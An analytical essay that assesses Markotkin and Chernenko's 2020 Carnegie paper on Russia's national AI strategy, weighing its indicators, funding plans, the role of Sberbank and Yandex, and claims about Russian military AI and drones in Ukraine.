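# Elena Chernenko and Nikolai Markotkin on Russia's AI Goals: The 2020 Carnegie Paper

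## What the paper argued about Russia's AI goals

Russia adopted a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2019, two years after President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia was late to adopt one; *The Outsider* (Nocetti 2020), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, counts it as the thirtieth country to do so.

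On 5 August 2020 the Carnegie Moscow Center, then the Russian office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Developing Artificial Intelligence in Russia*, Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko's assessment of the strategy. They compared the government's aims with the country's money, computers, specialists and companies. They concluded that Russia had "no chance of catching up with Washington and Beijing", even if it made AI its highest priority, but that under favourable conditions it could become "a serious player and even a local leader in certain areas".

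Chernenko is a special correspondent of the Moscow daily *Kommersant* and holds a doctorate in history. The PIR Center, a Russian think tank, lists her fields as cybersecurity and arms control. The Moscow Times reported that the Foreign Ministry removed her from its press pool in February 2022 for organising an open letter against the war in Ukraine, which more than 200 journalists signed. Markotkin had worked at the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank, managing media and government relations. With four co-authors, he wrote its Russian-language working paper on AI, Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues (2018), *International and Social Consequences of the Use of AI Technologies*, whose introduction warns of an arms race in a technology that no treaty covers. Both Chernenko and Markotkin came to AI from foreign affairs, and they drew on the evidence available to writers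 with that background, such as public rankings, official speeches and announced budgets.

### The 2019 strategy

Putin approved the strategy on 10 October 2019 by decree No. 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning and searching for answers without a predetermined algorithm, and achieve results on specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set includes software, infrastructure and data-handling services, so a computing centre falls within the definition. The strategy distinguishes "weak" AI, which solves narrow problems, from "strong" or general AI, which could think and adapt across many problems as a person does, and lists the creation of general AI among the aims of basic research.

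The goals fall into six areas, with one deadline in 2024 and another in 2030.

| Area | By 2024 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Significantly more articles, citations, registered results and applied solutions | No separate goal |
| Software | Open-source libraries under Russian coordination in wide use around the world | Russian developers among the leaders of the global market |
| Data | Labelled datasets available to Russian organisations on public platforms | Enough published data for all urgent tasks |
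| Hardware | High-performance data centres; Russian microprocessors equal to foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency | Those processors in wide use at home and abroad; data centres that run on them |
| People | Significantly more specialists, with attractive pay and conditions | World-class degree programmes; no shortage of specialists |
| Law | The necessary legal conditions in place | A flexible regulatory system at work |

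Few of these goals can be checked as written. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) objected that the measures of progress were vague and that it was unclear whether the money had been secured. The criticism is fair, although the strategy instructs the government to write an action plan with target values for both years. Markotkin and Chernenko report that the state plans of 2020 called for increasing Russian publications at top AI conferences from 30 in 2018 to 500 in 2030, and the number of specialists trained from 650 to 6,000. The publication target implies average growth of about 26 percent a year.

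The goal for microprocessors is the clearest exception, because speed and energy efficiency are measurable and the deadline was five years away. Markotkin and Chernenko mention it only in a phrase about improved hardware and never ask whether Russia could design and manufacture such chips. This omission matters in a paper about objectives and reality, since domestic processors were to be the basis of the strategy's data centres for 2030.

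The strategy barely addresses military use. National security appears once in the statement of overall goals, between the population's quality of life and the competitiveness of the economy, and the strategy does not mention weapons or the armed forces. CSET called this a significant omission given the army's work on robotics and command systems. Nocetti likewise describes the strategy as civilian on the surface. Markotkin and Chernenko also noticed this and concluded that the strategy favours commercial AI. That is a sound reading of the text, but it does not show what the Defence Ministry was doing under its own programmes.

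Their summary of the civilian goals is less reliable. They list a 50 percent increase in the number of organisations engaged in technological innovation, and a high-performance export sector in manufacturing and agriculture, among the strategy's key priorities. Both goals come from Putin's earlier and broader decree, *On National Goals and Strategic Objectives of the Development of the Russian Federation* (2018), which the strategy refers to for its priorities. The decree also sets a different innovation target, which is to raise the share of organisations that innovate *to* 50 percent. EWDN's *Technological development among national priorities* (2018) reports the same target in English. If one organisation in ten innovates, a 50 percent increase would bring the share to only 15 percent.

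They also write that Russia should have eliminated its lag behind developed countries by 2030. The strategy promises to eliminate the shortage of specialists by then, not the lag.

The drafters of the strategy Putin signed mostly seek a place for Russia in "the group of world leaders" and don't claim that it will overtake the United States or China. The main exception is basic research, where they want state support to assure Russian leadership in new techniques, including those aimed at general AI. Markotkin and Chernenko describe the goal for 2030 as global leadership "in certain AI-related areas", which is fairly close to the local leadership they think is possible. Their flat denial that Russia can catch up therefore answers Putin's talk of ruling the world better than it answers the strategy.

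### The steps of the argument

Chernenko and Markotkin began by describing how far Russia lagged behind in AI. It had few of the world's fastest computers and few AI start-ups, and it was missing from many international AI ratings. They attributed its absence from those ratings to the lack of an official strategy before late 2019. Russia did appear in the 2019 AI Readiness Index, cited by Nocetti, which ranked it 29th of 194 countries.

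Markotkin and Chernenko also call Russia's venture capital market small and argue that state grants cannot adequately replace it. Venture capital is investment in young, risky companies in return for a share of ownership, and American AI start-ups received more than $8 billion of it in 2018 alone. The paper gives no figure for the size of the Russian market, so readers have to judge it by the low number of start-ups.

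The state-controlled bank Sberbank drew up a plan for the government that envisaged spending 244 billion roubles on AI through 2024, a sum Chernenko and Markotkin call unique for Russian science. That is $3.3 billion at the exchange rate used elsewhere in the paper, about 73 roubles to the dollar. They put the American government's allocation for AI research at $4.9 billion for 2020 alone, and Chinese investment at tens of billions of dollars a year. If anything, these figures understate the gap with the United States, because the Russian total includes Sberbank's own money while the American figure excludes private investment. The Russian plan looks quite normal next to Germany's 3 billion euros through 2025 or Britain's 1 billion pounds.

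But the authors also see two assets: highly skilled computer specialists and large domestic IT companies such as Yandex, which runs the country's main search engine. They argue that, with sensible investment, these could bring results in the medium and long term. So Russia stays behind the two leaders overall but may still do well in particular fields.

Other researchers of the time agreed about the lag. In *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, Konaev and Dunham (2020) found that Russia trailed the United States and China on most of the measures that matter for AI, namely hardware, data, talent and investment. The *Artificial Intelligence Almanac* (2021), from Russia's NTI Competence Center for Artificial Intelligence at MIPT, took a similar view of the country's industry and called for three to five times as much funding for AI research. Konaev and Dunham's finding on talent seems to conflict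 with Markotkin and Chernenko's view, but the two are compatible if Russian specialists are good but too few. The government's plan to train nine times as many suggests that it saw the problem that way.

### What the indicators can show

**Supercomputers.** The TOP500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year by their speed at solving a large system of linear equations. Markotkin and Chernenko give the November 2019 figures of three machines in Russia, 228 in China and 117 in the United States. These counts ignore differences in speed, which change even the order of the leaders. According to TOP500 (2019), China had 45.6 percent of the systems and the United States 23.4 percent, but the American machines supplied 37.1 percent of the total performance and the Chinese 32.3 percent. HPCwire (2019) attributed the gap to the large number of web companies' machines in the lower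 part of the list. Among the top 100, the United States had 39 systems and China nine.

The Russkiy Mir Foundation's *Three Russian supercomputers entered top 500 of most powerful world computers* (2019) names the three Russian machines. Sberbank's Christofari, built for AI, entered in 29th place. The other two were Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2 and a computer belonging to Roshydromet, the state weather service. TOP500's *Main Computing Center of Roshydromet* shows that the weather computer ran on American Intel processors, ranked 465th in November 2019 and has not appeared since, so it had already left the list when the paper came out. The indicator therefore partly reflects a country's large-scale computing but shows rather little about how much of it serves AI.

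The 2019 World University Rankings listed 684 universities for computer science. Sixteen were Russian, and two of these, Moscow State University and ITMO in St Petersburg, were in the top hundred. This supports the claim that Russia can train good programmers. But a national AI industry depends on how many graduate each year, how many of them work on AI and how many stay in the country, which the rankings don't measure.

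Chernenko and Markotkin cited the company database Tracxn, which listed 168 AI start-ups in Russia, 6,903 in the United States and 1,013 in China. They doubted these figures because they found "start-ups" on the list that were twenty or thirty years old. The ratios between countries would still be accurate if such errors inflated every total to the same degree, but nobody had checked whether they did. The Sberbank plan gave a figure of 400 Russian companies working on AI, more than twice Tracxn's count of start-ups.

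The number of start-ups is also a flawed measure because it reflects how Russia organises its industry as well as the industry's size. Markotkin and Chernenko attribute the low Russian number partly to the dominance of established companies, but they also see those companies as one of the two strengths on which they base their hopes. A team building speech recognition would add one to the count if it worked in a new firm, but not if it worked inside Yandex.

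**Business use.** In a Microsoft survey, 30 percent of Russian companies were actively adopting AI, the highest share of any country studied, against an average of 22.3 percent. The authors treat this as a competitive advantage. It is the weakest of their indicators, because a company that adopts AI may have bought it abroad, and because survey results vary widely with the definition of AI and the choice of respondents. RUSSOFT's *80% of Russian companies use AI* (2019) reports a figure of about 80 percent from another study with Microsoft as a partner, which polled some 100 experts and covered four sectors. *The Spread of AI in Organisations of Different Sizes* (2026), from the statistics institute of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, puts use at 4.8 percent of the organisations surveyed and 14.9 percent of those with more than 500 employees.

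**Driverless cars.** Russia ranked 22nd of 25 countries in the 2019 Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index, yet Chernenko and Markotkin place Russian companies at the forefront of the technology. Both can be true because the index rates the country as a whole, and in 2020 Russia had only just put a bill on driverless cars before parliament. Companies were also asking the government to suspend parts of an international road-traffic convention that stood in their way. As evidence of the companies' technical quality, the paper cites road tests, which began in Moscow and Tatarstan in 2019 and spread to eleven more regions in March 2020. It doesn't give distances driven or accident rates, or compare the companies with American or Chinese competitors.

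### From two ratios to "no chance"

The case that Russia was far behind is based mostly on the supercomputer and start-up counts. Russia had three of the 500 supercomputers on the list, or 0.6 percent. It had 168 start-ups compared with 6,903 in the United States, or 2.4 percent of the American number. The table shows the remaining comparisons.

| | Russia | United States | China | Russia as % of US | Russia as % of China |
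|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 supercomputers | 3 | 117 | 228 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| AI start-ups | 168 | 6,903 | 1,013 | 2.4 | 16.6 |

These gaps are very large, but China had only 14.7 percent as many start-ups as the United States, and Markotkin and Chernenko still treat it as one of the two leaders. Russia had 16.6 percent as many as China, so the start-up gap cannot by itself rule out Russia's catching up with China.

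Both counts also cover only a single year, while "no chance" is a claim about the future. To match the United States in start-ups within ten years, Russia would have to increase its number 41-fold relative to the American one, or by about 45 percent a year. That would be difficult, but whether it is impossible depends on growth rates, which a single year's count does not show. Small counts can also change quickly. By November 2021, for example, Russia had seven machines on the TOP500 list, according to ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021).

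The spending figures support the conclusion better than either count does. A country that starts with less and adds less each year will fall further behind unless it uses its money far better than its rivals do. This is the paper's best argument for its pessimistic half, although Chernenko and Markotkin never put it in that form. It does not support their strongest claim, that Russia could not catch up *even if* AI became its highest priority. That would require an estimate of what Russia could spend if it tried, for instance as a share of its budget or national income, and they offer none. The evidence makes catching up very unlikely under the plans of 2020, which is a weaker claim than theirs but much easier to defend.

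### What "local leader" means

In the hopeful half of the forecast, a "local" leader probably means a country that is strong in particular areas of AI without leading the field as a whole. Early in the paper, Markotkin and Chernenko write that Russia may succeed in specific areas of AI and become a local leader "in those fields". "Local" could also be geographic, meaning that Russia would lead among its neighbours. But this was arguably already true when they made the forecast, since the strategy credits Russian search services and social networks with leading positions in Russia and the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of former Soviet states.

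Even in this sense the prediction is difficult to prove wrong. The authors discuss military systems, driverless cars and business use as promising, but their conclusion does not say which field Russia will lead in, though it remarks that the military sector is traditionally strong. They set no threshold for leadership, so it could mean first place in the world or fifth. They expect results in "the medium and long term", and only under "favorable conditions" that they do not specify. If Russia leads in nothing by 2030, a defender of the prediction could reply that conditions were unfavourable or that more time was needed. A defender could also count a Russian company's success in some narrow specialty as confirmation.

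The pessimistic half could be proved wrong much more easily, because it names the countries that Russia will not catch and applies whatever priority Russia gives to AI. Kiselev (2026) has since restated that half more harshly in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, also for Carnegie. Four months after the paper, Nocetti gave a slightly more definite version of the hopeful half. He expected Moscow to preserve "niches of expertise" for use in foreign policy and domestic governance, and he suggested that its real ambition might be a place among the top five AI powers, which one can at least look for in a ranking.

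A fair test of "local leader" needs three details that Markotkin and Chernenko left out: a field they discussed, a comparison with the best foreign work in it, and a date. The strategy's deadlines, 2024 and 2030, are the natural dates. Ranking among the world's top few seems a reasonable bar, since requiring first place would go beyond what the authors promised, and requiring only competence would make nearly every industrial country a local leader in something.

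## Whether companies, Sberbank or the state lead Russian AI

Large IT companies were one of the two strengths behind the hopeful half of the forecast. Markotkin and Chernenko expected commerce to drive Russian AI in the near future, with big companies contributing more than start-ups. By the end of 2020, two other studies had reached different conclusions. Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2020) argued in *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in the American foreign-policy journal *Orbis*, that state-owned firms lead, with Sberbank in front. Nocetti argued that the state plays the central role and wrote that the defence sector monopolises research and applications. Who leads affects the forecast, because a search-engine company, a state bank and a defence ministry would probably try to lead in different fields.

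### The case for commerce

Companies played a large part in writing the 2019 strategy. Sberbank coordinated the drafting, with contributions from Yandex, the internet company Mail.ru Group and the oil producer Gazprom Neft. In November 2019 these four formed the AI Russia Alliance with the mobile operator MTS and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a state investment fund. The alliance was meant to lobby for simpler procedures for introducing AI and for businesses to have a role in driverless transport and data legislation. Putin had called for a similar partnership between large companies and the state in October 2019, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Adopts National Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence*.

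Petrella and colleagues don't share this view, but they provide some of the best evidence for it. They describe AI projects that companies began for their own reasons before the government had a policy. Sberbank set up a venture fund for financial technology and AI in 2016. Yandex launched its voice assistant, Alice, in 2017 and agreed the same year to work with Gazprom Neft on machine learning for the oil industry. By 2020 Alice had 77 percent of the Russian market for voice assistants. Yandex's driverless cars had covered two million miles, a tenth as many as those of Waymo, Google's sister company.

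The alliance is weaker evidence. Petrella and colleagues saw little cooperation among its members, apart from successful lobbying for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test new technology under relaxed laws. The economy ministry supervises the alliance, and three of the six founders (Sberbank, Gazprom Neft and RDIF) belong wholly or mostly to the state.

### The case for state-owned firms

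In 2019 the government asked state-owned companies to draft plans for seven digital technologies. Rostec, the defence conglomerate, took 5G, and the nuclear corporation Rosatom took quantum computing. Sberbank took AI and also prepared the 2019 strategy and the AI Federal Project, the government programme for carrying it out. Rostec's subsidiaries competed to draft six of the plans, but none applied for AI. Petrella and colleagues suggest that some Kremlin officials may have preferred Sberbank because it would keep AI investment out of the hands of the military and the security services.

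Chernenko and Markotkin attribute Yandex's secondary role to the Kremlin's distrust. Yandex was privately owned and registered in the Netherlands, and Putin had hinted that the Americans on its board were agents of foreign influence. In 2019 a bill would have capped foreign ownership of key internet companies at 20 percent. That November Yandex agreed to create a foundation to represent the Kremlin's interests, with two seats on Yandex's board and the power to block the sale of more than 10 percent of Yandex's shares. The bill then disappeared from parliament.

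This is good evidence of distrust, but weaker evidence that distrust kept Yandex out of AI planning. Petrella and colleagues point out that Yandex did not apply to draft a plan, but by their own account the government had given that work to state-owned companies, so the absence of a private one is not surprising. Yandex also contributed to the strategy and joined the alliance. Petrella and colleagues do establish that Sberbank led the planning, but they agree that Yandex was a leading developer of the technology, which is close to Markotkin and Chernenko's view.

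### The case for the state

Nocetti's argument starts with research funding. In 2018 the federal budget paid for 67 percent of Russian research and development, while private sources paid for 79 percent in China and 77 percent in the United States. Defense One's *Russia's AI Quest is State-Driven* (2019) had already compared Russia with China in its headline. Nocetti also describes forms of control that require no spending. The government has pressed Russian internet companies to cooperate, and powerful business groups, some of them state corporations, compete to own the data of whole sectors such as health and education. The Yandex settlement supports this point, since the Kremlin gained a veto over a company it did not own.

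But the 67 percent covers research of every kind. In the AI road map, Sberbank's spending plan, the federal share was at most 37 percent. The decree of October 2019 only instructs the government to provide for the strategy in its draft budgets for 2020 to 2030, although Nocetti writes that it raised the AI budget from $1.3 billion to $6.1 billion. Petrella and colleagues found that the strategy lacked information on funding.

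The claim that the defence sector monopolises AI is overstated. Alice and Sberbank's voice assistants were civilian products. Petrella and colleagues cite outside estimates that put the Defence Ministry's AI spending at $12 million to $36 million a year, far less than Sberbank planned to spend.

### Is Sberbank a business?

Much of the disagreement depends on how one classifies Sberbank. The state owned 52 percent of it, according to Nocetti. German Gref, a former economy minister and confidant of Putin who has run the bank since 2007, has said that it is now an AI company rather than a retail bank. Markotkin and Chernenko call Sberbank state-owned, yet they describe the strategy it coordinated as largely corporate and conclude that the driving force will be commercial. They do not discuss whether majority state ownership changes that conclusion.

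Officials classified the bank in the same way. In the slides *Artificial Intelligence: First Steps*, Oksana Tarasenko (2019), a deputy economy minister, divided the financing of the country's AI programme into state and private. She listed the AI Federal Project as state financing and the government's agreements with Sberbank and RDIF as private, although RDIF is a state fund. The same slides place Gref among the people steering AI policy for the state, once beside the economy minister and once in a list that includes the prime minister. Anyone who takes official figures for "private" AI investment at face value will therefore overstate the role of private companies.

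In a 2020 interview with Mind Matters, Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian AI, preferred to speak of state and non-state efforts because the private sector was small and much of it depended on the state.

Sberbank's own interest is easier to establish. It offered 112 billion roubles for the road map, including almost 55 billion for AI in its own business, 34 billion for developing AI software, 13 billion for research and 4.5 billion for better data. Petrella and colleagues think that Gref could appear a good corporate citizen while making investments the bank would probably have made anyway. If so, almost a quarter of the national plan was Sberbank's own technology budget, which the plan did little to direct but the government could still count towards the total.

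Nocetti repeats a suggestion that the Kremlin wanted Sberbank's data to study and target voters. This is conjecture, and the bank's commercial interest is enough to explain its role.

### Two overlapping plans

Markotkin and Chernenko noticed "some confusion" over the government's instruments, which is understandable. Sberbank drafted both the AI road map and the AI Federal Project, and both belonged to a larger programme called Digital Economy. The road map came under that programme's Digital Technologies project, along with plans for 5G, quantum computing and other technologies. The economy ministry was responsible for the AI Federal Project, which dealt only with AI. Tarasenko's slides also show two documents called "road map". One covers AI as a digital technology, and the other is an action plan linked to the government's agreements with Sberbank and RDIF.

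The version of the road map the government approved in October 2019 came to 392 billion roubles, of which the federal budget was to supply 56.8 billion. The federal share was about 14.5 percent for every technology listed, from speech recognition to advanced methods, which suggests that the planners applied a formula and had not yet collected pledges from companies.

In February 2020 the total fell to 244 billion, which Petrella and colleagues describe as a downward revision. Federal money rose to 91 billion, while money from other sources dropped from 335 billion to 152 billion. Sberbank, which is majority state-owned, was to provide 112 billion of this. Together the bank and the federal budget would pay 83 percent of the total. All other contributors, including RDIF and every private company, would provide about 40 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that private business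 would drive the programme.

In November 2019, RDIF announced that it had raised $2 billion for Russian companies that use AI. This is about 146 billion roubles at the exchange rate in Markotkin and Chernenko's paper, so most of it must be outside the road map. The description is also broad, since a company can use AI without developing any.

The AI Federal Project shrank much more. Markotkin and Chernenko knew it as a proposal for 120 billion roubles. Petrella and colleagues report that the planned federal contribution had fallen from 90.5 billion to 29.4 billion when the government approved the project, a cut of two-thirds that they attribute to the pandemic. The project's official passport (2020), which sets out its tasks and targets, is dated 27 August 2020, three weeks after Markotkin and Chernenko published, so they could not have known the final figure. In September the government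 proposed 16.5 billion for 2021 to 2023. Because the project ran for four years and the proposal covered three, the yearly average would fall only from about 7.4 billion to 5.5 billion.

| Plan | Date | Total, billion roubles | Federal money, billion roubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI road map | October 2019 | 392 | 56.8 |
| AI road map | February 2020 | 244 | 91 |
| AI Federal Project, proposal | December 2019 | 120 | 90.5 |
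| AI Federal Project, as approved | August 2020 | not given | 29.4 |
| AI Federal Project, 2021–2023 only | September 2020 | not given | 16.5 |

The federal contributions to the two plans are nearly identical, at 91 billion and 90.5 billion, and the road map's figure came two months after Sberbank had costed the AI Federal Project. The planners most likely counted the same federal money in both, so it would be a mistake to add the plans together. If they did count the same money, the August decision also cut the road map's funding, and its total of 244 billion was out of date within a month of the paper's publication.

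### What the government spent

The later budget figures are close to the reduced plan. Russia's national AI portal, in *National strategy*, lists 24.1 billion roubles from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources for the AI Federal Project. The total is 29.2 billion, so the 29.4 billion that Petrella and colleagues call federal may have included some outside money. On either figure, the federal contribution came to between a quarter and a third of the original 90.5 billion.

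Realnoe Vremya's *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, an interview with an official, shows how the organisers planned to divide the money. They set aside more than 10 billion roubles for projects that companies would introduce or test, with business paying half. Six research centres were to receive 7 billion roubles by the end of 2024, a third of it from outside the budget. Nearly 1 billion would go to 116 hackathons (short programming contests).

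Figures for actual payments are much scarcer, and they don't give a total for the project. AK&M's *For 11 months, 300 AI startups received state support of 1.6 billion rubles* (2022) reports grants to almost 300 start-ups between January and November 2022, averaging a little over 5 million roubles each. Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI technology* (2023) reports that the government allocated 5.2 billion roubles of federal money to AI for 2024.

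The government probably spent nearly all of that sum. Korus Consulting (2025) reports that the Digital Economy programme as a whole used 99.7 percent of its 2024 budget, though the figure was only 64.3 percent in December. If the AI project used the same share of its budget every year, the government spent about 24 billion roubles on it over four years.

Russia's science ministry, in *AI Publications Exceeded Their Targets in 2024*, counted 165 articles in leading journals against a planned 90, and 111 papers at top conferences against the passport's target of 90. In Tarasenko's draft of October 2019, the first indicator was annual sales of Russian AI products, which were to grow from 2.1 billion roubles in 2018 to 80.1 billion in 2024. None of the passport's six indicators measures sales. This is a strange omission for a strategy that favours commercial AI, and it makes the project's reported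 success little evidence of whether Russian companies sold more AI.

### Sberbank after 2024

Sberbank's planned spending on AI has since grown far larger than the government's. *Sberbank Will Spend Undisclosed Amounts on AI* (Kommersant, 2026) reports that the bank's previous three-year strategy provided for 600 billion roubles of investment in AI. That is 200 billion a year, about nine times the annual average of the bank's road map pledge, without adjusting for inflation, and 38 times the federal allocation for 2024. *Kommersant* does not report how much of the planned amount the bank invested.

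Sberbank's strategy for 2027 to 2029, which Gref presented on 12 November 2026, puts the main emphasis on AI but discloses no sum. Gref said the bank would invest in its data centres and might buy companies in that market. He also promised a return on capital of at least 21 percent and said Sberbank would give up businesses with no prospect of profit in the medium term, except those it considers strategic. In the first nine months of 2026, its activities outside banking brought in 419 billion roubles and cost almost 536 billion.

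Sberbank thus behaves like a company, with profit targets and shareholders to answer to, but its largest shareholder is the state. Petrella and colleagues best describe the funding and planning. Markotkin and Chernenko were right that a large company would matter more than start-ups or ministries, but the one that came to matter most in the plans was a state bank. Nocetti is most convincing on the limits all these companies work within, because the government can change a company's ownership rules when it wants more control.

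### How the paper was received

The paper's clearest influence on later research is in the *Orbis* article, which cites it twice. The first citation accompanies April 2020 counts of AI start-ups from Tracxn, the database Markotkin and Chernenko also used: 193 in Russia, 8,161 in the United States and 1,226 in China. All three counts are higher than those the paper published that August, so the paper's figures were already somewhat old when it appeared. The ratio between Russia and the United States is almost the same in both sets.

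The second citation is attached to a sentence about an AI border-surveillance system, which the Carnegie paper does not mention. The citation probably belongs on the next page, where Petrella and colleagues list four Rostec subsidiaries that are developing AI weapons. Markotkin and Chernenko name the same four in the same order.

Petrella and colleagues cite the paper for facts in both places. They do not discuss its forecast, and they contradict its view of who drives Russian AI without saying so. One citing article is not enough to call the paper influential, and how Russian specialists responded to it remains unclear.

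## Whether military AI is Russia's strong field

Markotkin and Chernenko called the military sector one of the strongest in Russian AI, the closest they came to naming a field in which Russia could lead. The 2019 strategy, however, says almost nothing about defence. They admitted that secrecy made military programmes hard to assess, so they relied mostly on officials' statements and equipment the Defence Ministry had displayed.

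The claim that military AI is Russia's strong field is relative to other Russian AI. To be strong internationally, Russian military AI would also have to compare well with that of foreign armed forces, and Chernenko and Markotkin make that comparison only once, for command systems.

### Drones, automation and AI

Most of their evidence concerns vehicles without a crew.

| Evidence in the paper | What it shows about AI |
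|---|---|
| Officials' statements that the army had a full range of AI-based weapons | What the government wanted others to believe |
| Orlan-10, Forpost and Orion drones flown in Syria | Experience with drones, but nothing about their software |
| More than 1,900 drones in 2018, by a Russian general's estimate | The size of the fleet |
| Video of the first flight of the Okhotnik heavy combat drone, August 2019 | A prototype aircraft that could fly |
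| Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater vehicle due to enter service by 2027 | A plan for long voyages without a crew |
| "Kashtan", a tender of April 2020 worth up to 387.8 million roubles ($5.3 million) | Money for research on neural networks |

A drone can fly without AI. Under remote control, a person steers it by radio. With automation, it carries out set steps by itself, such as holding a course. AI is needed when the software has to judge something its designers could not spell out in advance, such as whether a shape in a video is a lorry.

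Nocetti warns that people in Russia and elsewhere often confuse AI with the automation of robots. He defines AI as a system's ability to work out how best to reach its objectives. He uses "automation" to mean the system's freedom to pursue those objectives, which English-language writers usually call autonomy. A weapon can have either without the other. A landmine contains no AI but explodes without a further human decision, while software that points out vehicles to a pilot uses AI but leaves the decision to the pilot.

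By this standard, Kashtan is the only item in the table that clearly concerns AI. The ministry wanted research on an experimental model for developing and training neural networks for a new generation of military systems. That is good evidence of interest, but a ministry still commissioning an experimental model probably doesn't have the full range of AI weapons its officials describe. Nocetti reports that the Russian military encyclopedia divides combat robots into three generations, and that the third, with AI-based control systems, had not got beyond prototypes in 2020.

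The Orion drone's record since then is a more direct test. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar describes the Orion as a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance. Its manufacturer, Kronshtadt, had advertised AI that would help the operator and coordinate groups of drones. Ukrainian forces shot Orions down repeatedly, and Bondar found no confirmed use of the coordinated groups. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

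### What the Defence Ministry spent

The estimate of $12 million to $36 million a year for the ministry's AI research seems to rule out a strong military AI sector. Petrella and colleagues compare it with the $7.4 billion a year that the American Defense Department spends on unclassified AI, 200 to 600 times as much. Even if the ministry spent ten times the upper estimate, the American department would still be spending about twenty times as much.

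Petrella and colleagues caution that secrecy makes the estimate's accuracy difficult to assess, and there are other reasons to doubt it. The American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC) put AI investment in the whole of Russia at 700 million roubles, or $12.5 million, a year, almost the same as the estimate's lower bound. If that was right, even the lower bound would mean that the ministry paid for nearly all Russian AI, which is hard to believe because Sberbank and Yandex were already investing in it.

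The costs of individual programmes also fit the range poorly. Kashtan alone could have cost 15 percent of the upper figure. The Foundation for Advanced Research, Russia's counterpart to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had about $60 million a year according to Nocetti, though only part of this went to AI. The ministry also set aside more than 21 billion roubles, or $330 million, to buy a single command system, Akatsia-M.

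The range is therefore best treated as a rough guess about narrowly defined research. It makes a broad Russian lead in military AI very unlikely, but it leaves out AI that the army buys or gets from civilian developers. The war has shown that the army can get a lot of AI in these ways.

More money could not quickly solve the staffing problem in Russia's defence industry. In 2016 half of its companies were short of workers, and only 4 percent of its specialists were under 30.

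### The claim about faster command

The Carnegie paper's only foreign comparison comes from Roger McDermott of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He believed that the new AI-based command systems the army had shown at its Tsentr 2019 exercise let Russia make decisions faster than NATO.

*Moscow Showcases Breakthrough in Automated Command and Control*, the article in Jamestown's Eurasia Daily Monitor that makes this argument, explains how the software was supposed to work. Staff officers used to collect reports from their units and summarise them almost by hand. The new system would gather data on troops, the enemy, roads, weather and ammunition, and within seconds offer the commander several plans, ranked by their chance of success. The commander could set it to prioritise speed, low losses or efficient use of resources, and would then choose a plan.

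The description is plausible, but there is little evidence of an advantage. Almost everything about the software comes from one report in the newspaper *Izvestia*, which drew on the Defence Ministry and comments from the editor of a military magazine and the head of a telecoms research company. The article contains no decision times for either side and no analysis of NATO software. The magazine editor himself pointed out that the system's accuracy depended on the data it received.

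In CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Bondar reports that a unified control system for tactical units, also tested at Tsentr 2019, suffered from unreliable data links, uneven integration across units and weak resistance to jamming. Russia has still not fielded a complete automated command system that connects its sensors, commanders and weapons. In early 2025 Russian military scholars wrote that the army also lacked a full system for managing drones and was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. Their admission is more persuasive than the ministry's 2019 announcement because it reflects badly on their own side.

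CSIS blames organisation more than technology. State research institutes that are good at building missiles are poorly suited to writing software, and they still collect users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires. Soldiers turned to commercial programs instead, including a navigation app for hikers and Discord, a chat service for gamers that the Russian authorities banned in 2024.

Most replacements came from volunteers and civilian engineers. The most successful, Glaz/Groza, passes targets from drone operators to artillery crews and has cut the time from detection to strike from hours to minutes. The army then spread it through its academies and training centres. Russia did speed up some decisions, but they were those of drone teams and gun batteries, and the improvement came years after McDermott credited Russian headquarters with an advantage.

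AI plays a modest role in these systems. Russian specialists rate image and signal recognition as fairly mature, at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness. They rate language processing, which a headquarters would need to handle orders and reports, at levels 1 to 3. Official doctrine leaves decisions to human commanders. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) found this view already prevalent when they surveyed the military debate in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, although some Russian writers expected full autonomy to become inevitable.

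### AI in the drone war

Samuel Bendett wrote in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) that, more than two years into the full-scale war, it was still difficult to tell whether Russia had used any AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. He noted that the war had often exposed a wide gap between what Russia said about its forces and what they could do, and he expected a similar gap with AI.

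Much more evidence was available by 2026. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 found no equipment for an operator to control them, but did find enough computing power to run recognition software. V2Us had also appeared to choose targets and act as a group.

The physical evidence is strong for the later drones, but the best-known incident is weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. V2Us recovered that June and July still carried communications equipment, so an operator may have had some part in the attack. CSIS also acknowledges that it inferred how the drones coordinate.

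Other Russian drones use AI for fewer tasks. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, is linked to Kalashnikov, one of the four Rostec subsidiaries that Markotkin and Chernenko named. The company advertises the drone's improved target recognition, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one celebrated strike thought a person had been steering. If the cheaper Molniya loses its connection, it can continue towards a target its operator has already chosen. Volunteer engineers first built the Molniya in their workshops, and the state then paid for mass production. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model and 400 Lancets.

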